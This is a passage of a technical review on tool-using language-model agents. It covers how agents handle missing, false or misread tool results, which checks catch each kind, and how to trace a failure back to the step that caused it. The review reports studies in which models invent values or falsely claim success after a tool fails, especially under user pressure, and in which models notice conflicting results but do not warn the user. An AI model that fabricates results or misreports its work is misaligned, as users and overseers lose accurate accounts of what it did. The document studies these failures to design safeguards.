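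These rates overstate how often the model made up a number, because they also count responses that gave the unusable text itself, such as "[REDACTED]", as the answer. A user would probably notice such text, and Husky's code writer could not calculate with it. An invented area would be more dangerous because it could pass through the rest of the run unnoticed.

The wording of the prompt also mattered, but less than the presence of an error message. Without the instruction to rely on the tool, 10.17% of responses were dishonest. With the standard prompt from CrewAI, a framework for building agents, the rate was 24.67%, although Sethi and colleagues measured this with a slightly different procedure. They examined the standard prompts of nine such frameworks, and none included instructions for what to do when a tool fails.

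Models don't always report a tool's failure honestly, even when they can see the error. For *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 tasks in which a tool had already failed, for example because an attachment was missing or a program had crashed. Six models read the user's request and the failure message, then wrote a reply. With ordinary instructions, 22.8% of replies falsely claimed success, and 28.3% included details that the model could not have known.

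Pressure from the user probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. In some of Zhu and colleagues' tasks, the user demanded a choice between fixed options or asked the model to hide the failure. The first three models they tested falsely claimed success in 85.0% of replies to the forced-choice tasks. The rate was near zero when the request was neutral, was urgent or mentioned an expected answer. Forced-choice tasks were a fifth of the total, so they account for 17.0 percentage points of these models' overall rate of 28.5%. The tasks also differed in content, so the wording may not explain the whole gap.

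Husky's division of work offers some protection here, because if a user demanded a number no matter what, the rewriter that handles search results would never receive that demand.

### When the tool returns a plausible falsehood

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) compared explicit errors with wrong values that came without warning. Agents carried out 24 multi-step tasks in simulated systems, including travel booking and stock trading. In most runs, a program introduced a single fault: a timeout, a missing tool, a renamed parameter or a wrong value. The wrong values kept the expected form. For example, a number might be 20% to 60% too high or too low, or a list might lack one item.

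The experiment used a reasoning and a non-reasoning version each of Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3. After each fault, a judge model assessed from the agent's next message whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. The analysis excluded 226 of the 1,920 trials because the planned fault never occurred. The table leaves out fault-free trials in which the tool produced an error of its own.

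| What the tool returned | Trials | Agent treated it as a problem |
|---|---|---|
| an explicit error | 936 | 91.3% |
| a plausible wrong value | 374 | 58.8% |
| a correct result | 306 | 26.8% |

The bottom row shows that agents often objected when nothing was wrong. If they raised false alarms at the same rate when the value was wrong, they recognized the error itself in only about 44% of those trials: (58.8 − 26.8) / (100 − 26.8). This is a rough estimate. The judge missed any doubts that the agent didn't write down, and it agreed with a human reader on 86% of a sample.

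Reasoning models recovered from faults about as well as the non-reasoning versions. They treated faults as problems 9.3 points less often but changed their next action 10.4 points more often.

Wrong values had little effect on the final state of the simulated systems, such as which bookings existed. Two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state 63.3% of the time, compared with 60.4% when one of the two runs had a wrong value. But a false figure can appear in the agent's report to the user even when it changes no bookings, and in the map question that report is the agent's whole task.

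*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) measured how often false content reached the final answer. The researchers gave 14 models three tools and altered what each tool returned. Web searches returned support for plausible wrong answers to factual questions. A sub-agent, another model that summarized documents on request, replaced a main claim with a false one. A code executor returned arithmetic results wrong by a factor of up to 2, some with the sign reversed.

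| Tool | False content in the final answer | The same, where the model was right without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| sub-agent | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| code executor | 35.5% | 33.5% |

The right-hand column is the better measure of excessive trust, because in many of these runs the false result replaced a correct answer that the model could already give. An agent that doesn't know an answer has good reason to accept a search result and no way to know that a researcher has altered it. More capable models had the same problem, with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 each adopting the false search answer in about half of their runs on a smaller set of questions.

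An agent may not notice even a large error in a tool's result. When the code executor's results were wrong by a factor of between 2 and 101, the models still used them 24.5% of the time. Mistaking square kilometers for square miles makes an area wrong by a factor of 2.59, which is within that range.

The danger grows when one tool's result feeds another, as in the map question. Yang, Song and colleagues gave six models 54 tasks that required finding a fact and then using it in a calculation. The models got over 98% of answers right when both tools worked, but accuracy fell to between 20% and 26% when both returned false results.

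When two Qwen3 reasoning models used a tool's false calculation, their reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% and 96% of cases, and often included the correct value. Yet across all 14 models, only 4.2% of the final answers that used false search or code results included a warning to the user. Husky's planner doesn't write out its reasoning, so its output wouldn't show such a conflict.

The researchers planted the errors in these experiments, whereas Liu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *ToolGate*, studied mistakes that tools made on their own. Their agent answered questions about images with tools that read text, locate objects and estimate depth. They asked the agent for its best answer just before and after each call. In a sample of 309 calls where the agent had the right answer and the tool was wrong, the agent switched to a wrong answer 43 times (13.9%). They call this a rough estimate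 because two rounds of automatic labeling disagreed on 35% of the sampled calls.

The rate may be lower because the image gave the agent evidence independent of the tool. But such evidence doesn't always help. In a controlled test, Liu, Song and colleagues told the agent that a detector had not found an object that was plainly in the picture. The agent then gave an average probability of 0.142 that the object was visible, compared with 0.993 when the detector reported it correctly. Telling the agent to distrust tools that contradicted the image raised the average probability only to 0.461.

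### When the result is right but the agent misreports it

There is less direct evidence about misread results, but tests with working tools give a rough upper limit on how often they occur. In the prompt experiments by Yang, Song and colleagues, six models answered 99.8% of arithmetic problems correctly when the code executor returned the right result, and 94.2% of factual questions correctly when the search results were accurate. The 5.8% they got wrong could include misread results and other mistakes. Recent models therefore seem to copy a plain value reliably, although these tests didn't include units that could be confused, and Husky's rewriter is an older and smaller model.

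Models make more mistakes when a correct result contradicts what they remember, as in the *MemToC* tests. A result can also be hard to report correctly when its meaning depends on a rule it doesn't include. Singh and colleagues found examples in their audit of ToolUniverse, a platform that connects agents to scientific databases. One database, ChIP-Atlas, scores regions of DNA that stand out in an experiment. The score is −10 × log₁₀(*Q*), where *Q* is roughly the expected share of false positives, so a score of 20 means 1% and 50 means 0.001%. The agent received valid scores but described them as a general measure of confidence.

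Another example comes from KEGG, a database that describes each biological pathway as a series of required steps, some of which have alternatives. If a pathway needs "A or B" and then "C or D", A and C are enough, but A and B are not. The agent correctly treated genes in the same group as alternatives and wrote that missing one did no harm, but it didn't add that the pathway needs at least one gene from every group.

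A similar mistake produced the wrong date in Husky's training solution about a football game. The date in the snippet was for something else, just as 695,662 is the figure for square kilometers.

Singh and colleagues confirmed 91 failures and recorded misinterpretation by the agent in only five. They traced 52 of the failures to the databases' programming interfaces and 25 to the code that connects those interfaces to the agent. The low count of misinterpretations doesn't show that agents rarely misread results, because the auditors chose their tests by looking for faults in the tools. Most tests also involved a single database, which gives an agent fewer chances to get confused than a long task does.

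Some failures combine a faulty result with a misleading report. Singh and colleagues give the example of an interface that returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, which the agent presents as "the records". Each record is accurate, but the agent wrongly implies that the list is complete. The researchers noticed that their agent usually disclosed explicit failures, such as a refused login, but often didn't mention that a list might be incomplete.

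### What each remedy catches

No single remedy covers all three cases. The table shows what each remedy could catch in an agent like Husky. Most entries are inferred from how the remedy works, because nobody has tested all the remedies on one system.

| Remedy | Missing result | False result | Misread result |
|---|---|---|---|
| required status field | usually | no | no |
| raw result in the planner's history | sometimes | only if the planner has reason to doubt it | sometimes |
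| verifier built on the same model | sometimes | only if the model knows better | sometimes, if it reads the raw result |
| second source | often | yes, unless both sources share the error | yes, unless the rewriter repeats its mistake |
| unit check | no | no | yes, if the unit changed |
| range check | if the invented value is implausible | if the false value is implausible | if the misread value is implausible |

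The status field has the strongest experimental support. Sethi and colleagues required the model to report retrieval as OK or FAILED before answering. They also listed what counts as a failure, including empty, redacted and unreadable results. Dishonest responses fell from 14.10% to 0.87%. Instructions to verify the result, without a status to report, reduced the rate only to between 4.51% and 6.54%. Sethi and colleagues conclude that the model needs a permitted alternative to answering.

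In Husky, the rewriter could write the status, and the program could send any failed step back to the planner. The program should also treat a missing status as a failure, because when models in the experiment left the status out, 46% to 49% of their responses presented an unsupported value.

Zhu and colleagues tested a longer form with four fields: status, evidence, limitation and next action. False claims of success fell from 22.8% to 0.8%, compared with 9.3% for a general instruction to be open about failures. But the tool always failed in both experiments, so they don't show how often a status field would make a model reject a good result. The field also can't catch a false or misread result. In the run with the wrong unit, retrieval worked, so a status of "OK" would be accurate.

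Husky's program could also detect some missing results itself. If a step asks for an area, for example, the program could search the snippet for a number followed by a unit of area and return an explicit error if it finds none. Sethi and colleagues' results suggest that the rewriter would then be much more likely to report the failure.

**Showing the planner the raw result** would let it compare "695,662 km²" with the rewriter's sentence. This would take little computation because the snippets are short. However, Husky's planner learned from histories without raw results, so it would need new training examples, and it might still miss the difference. Seeing the raw result also offers little protection when the result itself is false. The agents tested by Yang, Song and colleagues read the altered results directly and still accepted many of them.

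Telling an agent to be careful has had mixed results. When Kraishan added an instruction to check each result briefly, the two Claude models treated wrong values as problems in 59.6% of trials, compared with 60.6% without it. Yang, Song and colleagues told six models to verify conflicting results with further tool calls. The models then used false search results 70.0% of the time, down from 75.4%, and false code results 30.4% of the time, down from 40.2%. They lost almost no accuracy when the tools were right. The search figure may understate the benefit, because each question had one fixed false answer and a repeated search would probably have returned it again.

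Labeling search results as low-reliability reduced their use only to 70.3%, and it requires knowing which results to label. Further training did little better. The largest reduction among the main methods was 4.7 points, and it came with a 1.7-point loss in accuracy on correct results.

A verifier such as AgentFlow's can flag a doubtful result before the agent relies on it. But after a search, AgentFlow's verifier has only a summary to check. If that summary had changed square kilometers to square miles, the verifier could flag the figure only if it seemed too large.

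The verifier and the planner started from the same model, so if that model learned a wrong area, both may accept a snippet that agrees with it. If the wording of a step leads the model to misread a unit, the model may misread it again when checking. Sethi and colleagues cite research in which language models favored text similar to their own. They also cite a 2026 study by Advani of how well model judges detect false claims of success. No judge scored above 0.65, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

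A different model would make a better verifier, especially if it reads the raw result before it sees the rewritten sentence. It could extract the number and unit, and the program could compare them with those in the sentence. The agent also has to act on any conflict the verifier finds, since the Qwen3 models could recognize a conflict and still put the false value in the answer.

Checking **a second source** is the most direct way to detect a false result. For Texas, the program could search for a page from another publisher and compare the areas. The sources need to be independent, because websites often copy figures from one another. They also need to report the same quantity. The land area and total area of Texas differ by almost 3%, enough to change the answer by about 74 square inches, so the program shouldn't dismiss a difference that size as rounding.

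A second source could also reveal the wrong unit. If it gave 268,597 square miles, the first figure would be 2.59 times as large, and there are 2.59 square kilometers in a square mile. But if the second page also used square kilometers, the same rewriter might make the same mistake, and the two wrong figures would match.

Another approach is to make fewer calls. Liu, Song and colleagues trained a small program to decide whether each proposed call was worth making. With one model, it cut the average from 2.73 calls per question to 1.02 while roughly preserving accuracy. Fewer calls mean fewer opportunities for false results to enter the context, but the program decides before the tool runs, so it can't detect a bad result. If the agent skipped the search for the map question, it would have to rely on its memory.

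**Unit and range checks** don't need a language model. A unit check looks for each number from the raw result in the output and compares the units in the two texts. It would stop the constructed run at the first step, because 695,662 appears with km² in one and square miles in the other. If the rewriter had converted the area, the program could repeat the conversion to verify it. The check doesn't work when the snippet gives a number without a unit.

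A range check compares a value with known limits. Alaska, the largest state, covers about 665,000 square miles, so a program with that limit would reject 695,662 for Texas. But it would miss the same mistake for Washington, because the state's area in square kilometers, about 184,827, is also a believable number of square miles for a large state. With the correct area for Texas, the agent would then calculate a difference of 838 square inches instead of 1,972, and every figure in its history would be within the limit.

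## Finding the step that caused a failure

Once a wrong figure gets past the checks, it stays in the solution history and later models use it. When the final answer is wrong, several sound steps may separate it from the original mistake. Fixing the agent requires tracing the error back to the step that caused it, and in tests both people and language models often disagree about which step that was.

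### How errors add up

Because each step builds on earlier outputs, a small error rate per step can make a long run likely to fail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the planner chooses a suitable tag with probability 0.98, the expert model and its tool carry out the step correctly with probability 0.95, and the rewriter reads the result correctly with probability 0.97. If all these outcomes are independent, a step succeeds with probability 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.97 ≈ 0.903, and a run of *n* steps succeeds with probability of about 0.903ⁿ.

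| Steps in the run | No repairs | Agent repairs half of its failed steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 0.36 | 0.61 |

For a ten-step run to succeed nine times in ten without repairs, each step would have to succeed about 99% of the time.

The calculation assumes that errors in different places are independent. This assumption fails when a planner reads a useless output and searches again. The last column shows how much such recovery could help, but it applies only to errors that the agent notices.

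Errors can also cause later errors. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) cites ChainSWE, a benchmark in which coding agents fix several bugs in the same program. The agents' success rate per bug was 58.9% when they started each repair from a correct copy of the program, and 36.5% when they started from the code left by their earlier repairs.

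The multiplication is exact if the developer measures the 0.90 only on steps where every earlier step was correct. An average over all steps includes some that come after an earlier mistake, so multiplying it counts the original mistake more than once and makes long runs look worse than they are.

### Where an error shows and where it began

In this constructed run on the map question, the query writer leaves out the word "state".

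| Step | Tag | Query or code | Raw result | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the area of Texas in square miles. | [search] | area of Texas in square miles | 268,597 square miles | The area of Texas is 268,597 square miles. |
| Find the area of Washington in square miles. | [search] | area of Washington in square miles | Washington, D.C., covers 68 square miles | The area of Washington is 68 square miles. |
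| Compute the difference in area between Texas and Washington on the map. | [code] | `print(round((268597 - 68) / 100))` | 2685 | Texas will be 2,685 square inches larger than Washington on this map. |
| The answer is 2,685. | [finish] | none | none | none |

The right answer is 1,972. The failure began in the second step, where the query was ambiguous, the snippet described the city, and the rewriter dropped "D.C." from its sentence. Someone comparing the run with the answer key first finds a mismatch in the third step, because the key doesn't include the two areas. But the third step's code uses both areas exactly as the history gives them, and Python subtracts them correctly.

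The same pattern occurs over more steps in real runs. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a travel-planning agent that, starting at step 73, recorded nightly lodging prices as two-night totals. The wrong total remained through later planning and checking, even though the agent corrected a separate mistake in its food and activities budget. In an example from *DeFA* (2026), an agent retrieved a table of film rankings at step 12, misused it at step 16 and gave the wrong count at step 19.

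In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how long errors took to become visible in 1,184 failed runs by coding agents. The median step was 7 for the error that decided the outcome, about 12 for the point after which the agent never got back on track, and about 16 for the first outward sign of failure. An auditor who starts reading at the first outward sign will therefore often start after the error that decided the outcome.

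### What counts as the decisive error

The usual definition of the decisive error depends on what would have happened if the agent had got one step right. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AgenTracer*, define it as the earliest action whose correction is enough to turn failure into success. Let Ω be 1 for a successful run and 0 for a failed one, and let *R*(τ, *t*) be run τ with step *t* corrected and everything after it run again. The decisive step is then

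*t*\* = the smallest *t* for which Ω(τ) = 0 and Ω(*R*(τ, *t*)) = 1

(The equation in *AgenTracer* has the two outcomes the wrong way round, but its algorithm has them right.)

In the constructed run, replacing 68 with 71,362 in the second output should lead to 1,972. Correcting the third output or the final answer would also give 1,972, which is why the definition needs the word "earliest". It also needs some limit on what a correction may contain. Otherwise, a "correction" of the first step could look up both states at once and make the run succeed, even though nothing was wrong with that step.

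TraceElephant, a benchmark from Chen, Wang and colleagues' *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (April 2026), instead defines the cause as the earliest step at which failure becomes inevitable. If a later module is supposed to catch a mistake, the benchmark treats the run as recoverable until that module misses it, then assigns the failure to that module. Suppose AgentFlow made the same bad search, and its verifier accepted the area of the city. The definition by correction would still identify the search as the cause, while TraceElephant's would identify the verifier's step.

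It is hard to say when a failure in Husky became "inevitable", because someone has to decide what the agent could reasonably have done. Husky's searches and calculations change nothing in the outside world, so the planner could in principle search again at any point before [finish]. On that reading, almost every failure becomes inevitable only at the end. But at temperature 0, the planner always gives the same reply to the same history. If only the steps it would actually write count as possible, the failure may have been inevitable from the start.

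The definition by correction is hard to apply to failures with several causes. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends it to such cases by choosing the step whose correction would reduce the failure most. In one example, the task was to find the missing character in a program written in Unlambda, an obscure programming language. A web-browsing agent returned incomplete definitions at step 8, the orchestrator passed them on at step 9, and an assistant made up a solution from them at step 12. In the paper's analysis, correcting step 8 or 9 would help but not fully solve the problem, so the paper names step 12.

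Some failures have no decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, examined 596 failures on τ-bench, a simulation of customer service. For each change the agent made to the database, a program tested whether the correct actions could still reach the goal. Only 66 failures (11.1%) had a change that put the goal out of reach. In most of the others, the agent stopped too soon. For other agents and tasks, the share of failures with a confirmed decisive step ranged from 0% to 87.4%.

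When there is no such step, Naagarajan and Streif label the point where the agent gave up, which is usually the end of the run. On three sets of runs made up mostly of these failures, always choosing the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time. A method's score therefore means little unless it is compared with this baseline.

People also disagree about which step caused a failure. For LongRCA Bench, 22 graduate students in computer science marked the step where each failure began. When two of them marked the same run, they chose the same step in 40.3% of pairs and came within five steps of each other in 50.3%. Two experts then settled the disagreements. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats such disagreement as information about the failure instead of noise to remove, which seems sensible when any of several corrections could have prevented the failure.

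Zhao and colleagues report much higher agreement, from 0.78 to 0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. But their annotators started from a draft by Claude Opus 4.6, which may have drawn them toward the same answer.

### Reading the trace

The method that takes the least effort is to give a language model the whole trace and ask which step caused the failure. Who&When, a benchmark introduced in 2025, made this a standard test. It has 184 failed runs from 127 systems. The 126 runs from teams of agents that a program assembled average 8.7 steps, and the 58 from hand-designed systems average 51.6.

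Researchers usually report step accuracy and agent accuracy. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines step accuracy as how often a method names the right step, and agent accuracy as how often the step it names belongs to the right agent. High agent accuracy is easier to achieve because an agent may act many times in a run. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* reports that the best automated methods in the original Who&When tests reached 53.5% agent accuracy but only 14.2% step accuracy, and that some methods did worse than random guessing.

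Models often attribute an error to the point in a run where it becomes visible. Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Broke the System?*, found that agents that verify or retrieve information late in a run were among those most often wrongly identified as the cause. Chen, Wang and colleagues divided runs of Magentic-One, a system with an orchestrator and specialist agents, into thirds. Accuracy in identifying the decisive step was 8% when that step was in the first third, 19% in the second and 52% in the last.

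Xia and colleagues use AgentLocate to try to improve on a single reading of the trace. A judge model proposes the step that caused the failure, and three evaluators reread the trace and either confirm that step or select another. The program adds up their votes, weighted by the confidence each one reports. It then fine-tunes the judge on the evaluators' comments and uses the fine-tuned judge for new failures.

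AgentLocate correctly identified the step that caused the failure in up to 38.1% of the program-assembled Who&When runs. This would be 16 of 42 runs, the test set size that the percentages suggest. The three evaluators are the same model with different prompts, so they may miss the same errors as the judge. AgentLocate also only predicts what a correction would do, without running it.

### Replaying the run with a correction

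AgenTracer does run the correction. An analyzer model receives the failed trace, the error messages and the right answer. Working forward from the first step, it proposes a small correction to one step at a time without revealing the whole solution, and the program reruns the agent from that step. The program labels the first step whose correction leads to success as the error. It also creates new failures by corrupting one action in a successful run and keeping the result if the run then fails. The error's location is known in these cases, but a planted error may not resemble a natural one.

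Together, the two procedures produced more than 2,000 labeled runs. Zhang, Wang and colleagues used these runs to train the AgenTracer model, which has 8 billion parameters and identifies the step that caused a failure from the trace alone. They report that it did better on Who&When than much larger models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. But in tests by Xia and colleagues, its step accuracy on the program-assembled runs was 2% to 12%.

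A rerun can succeed by luck, which makes the wrong step look like the cause of the failure. AgenTracer's printed algorithm has this problem because it reruns each step once and stops at the first success. Suppose the real error is in the fifth step, and a rerun has a one in five chance of succeeding without any useful correction. The algorithm then has a 59% chance (1 − 0.8⁴) of stopping too early and identifying the wrong step. Repeating each rerun, and also rerunning the agent with no correction, would show how much of the success is due to luck.

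A replay also has to start from the same state as the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved and restored 24 states of a simulated run in which tools sometimes failed at random. Restored copies of the same state always behaved alike, but they diverged from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. Comparing the copies only with each other would not have revealed the problem. The saved state had left out the program's position in its sequence of random numbers, and saving that position too made every copy match the original. The test used a fixed program in place of a language model, and none of the differences changed the final grade.

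Husky has only the question and the history to restore. For the run with the wrong Washington, an auditor would first continue from the second step without changing anything, using the stored search results. If the answer is again 2,685, the auditor can correct one thing at a time:

| Correction | Expected result if nothing else goes wrong |
|---|---|
| add "state" to the query and search again | The snippet gives 71,362 square miles, and the answer is 1,972. |
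| keep the snippet, but write "Washington, D.C., covers 68 square miles" as the output | The planner may notice the wrong place and search again. |
| replace the second output with the state's area | The answer is 1,972. |

This test is finer than most because it separates the models within a step, but it may trace the failure to more than one model. If the first two corrections each make the run succeed, either the query writer or the rewriter could have prevented the failure. The planner could have too, by writing "Washington state". Choosing the earliest of these as the cause is a convention, and a developer might find the rewriter easier to fix.

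### Following dependencies between steps

Other methods try to reconstruct which steps contributed to the answer. DCFA asks a language model to list suspicious steps and draw a graph of how steps influenced one another. It links two steps only if the earlier one seems both necessary and sufficient for the later one. It then follows the links from its first suspect, imagines correcting each step, and estimates how much each correction would improve the answer. Wang, Wang and colleagues report step accuracy, averaged over six models, of 44.8% on the program-assembled Who&When runs and 20.7% on the hand-designed ones. The method takes about 300 seconds per run, compared with 15 for a single reading.

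In *CoLFA*, Luo, Ling and Fang (2026) build the links with fixed rules. Their program starts from the agent that gave the final answer and works backward, following handoffs between agents and distinctive numbers or phrases that appear in more than one step. A language model then processes the selected steps, with a short overview of the whole run, and picks the decisive one. In a Husky trace, this matching could link a figure in the code, such as 71,362, to the search that found it.

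Luo and colleagues also reran ten rival methods under the same conditions. The table gives step accuracy for some of them with GLM-5.3-Flash as the model. The first row, from Naagarajan and Streif, is the best result from always naming the first, middle or last step.

| Method | Who&When, program-assembled | Who&When, hand-designed | LongRCA Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| always the same position | 16 | 12 | not reported |
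| one reading of the whole trace | 12.7 | 3.5 | 1.1 |
| reading step by step | 35.7 | 19.0 | 8.3 |
| DCFA | 43.7 | 20.7 | not tested |
| CORRECT, which uses patterns from past errors | 53.2 | 25.9 | 20.4 |
| CoLFA | 54.8 | 29.3 | 23.6 |

Methods have improved since 2025, but CoLFA's lead is small. Over all 184 Who&When runs, CoLFA found the right step in 86 and CORRECT found it in 82. The models were given the right answer to each task, which an auditor often won't have.

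LongRCA Bench is harder. Its 1,140 failed runs average 156 steps, and the error typically comes 48 steps before the end. Zhang, Feng and colleagues got their best result on the full set, 24.1%, with a method that retrieves suspicious steps and compares them with the instructions that led to them. The same method reached 31.5% on a smaller sample with the model Kimi K3. The human annotators agreed on the exact step only two times in five, so unreliable labels may partly explain the low scores.

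*BLADE* (2026) reports the highest average among these late 2026 results, 57.6% over five sets of natural and planted failures. The model scored 52.0% on those sets just by reading the whole trace once, so they were probably much easier for it than the runs in the table.

### Whether fuller traces and separate modules help

Recording more of the run helps to find the step that caused a failure. Chen, Wang and colleagues collected 220 failed runs for TraceElephant and logged what each module received as well as what it wrote. They then removed parts of the record and asked a model that could search the trace to find the decisive step.

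| What the model could read | Agent accuracy | Step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| full trace | 66% | 30% |
| no task description or system configuration | 57% | 23% |
| no inputs to the modules | 56% | 19% |
| outputs only | 54% | 17% |

Seeing each module's input made the largest difference to step accuracy. Without it, a reader can't easily tell whether a module received a wrong figure or invented it. This is good evidence for storing the exact input to every model.

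Being able to rerun the system added less, raising step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%, or six more runs out of 220. Removing the right answer from the full trace lowered step accuracy to 26.1%.

But a model does not necessarily benefit from reading everything. When Luo and colleagues gave CoLFA's model the original text of every step, without selecting or organizing it, accuracy with GLM-5.3-Flash fell from 46.7% to 39.1% on Who&When and from 23.6% to 19.3% on LongRCA Bench. An auditor needs a complete trace and a way to pick out the parts that are relevant to the answer.

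There is no comparable evidence that separate modules make the decisive step easier to find. TraceElephant includes two multi-agent systems and one single-agent system, SWE-Agent, whose planning and tool use the annotators labeled as separate components. Step accuracy was 30.6% and 30.8% for the multi-agent systems and 29.6% for SWE-Agent. The comparison is rough, because SWE-Agent worked on software and the others on general research tasks. Still, if dividing the work among agents made failures much easier to trace, accuracy might have been noticeably higher for the multi-agent systems.

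These results weaken the general claim that modular traces are easy to audit, but they don't establish whether Husky's are. Most of the benchmarks use general multi-agent systems, whose agents write long messages and have loosely defined roles. Husky's runs and steps are short, and a program can use its fixed tags to determine what evidence, if any, should be present. In the run with the wrong Washington, an auditor with the full trace could find the bad search in a minute by comparing the snippet with the question.

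A fair test would give the same tasks to a planner with fixed tags and to a single-model agent, plant the same errors in both, and store equally complete traces. If auditors found the planted errors more often in the planner's traces, that would be evidence that dividing the task helps them, and not just better logging.
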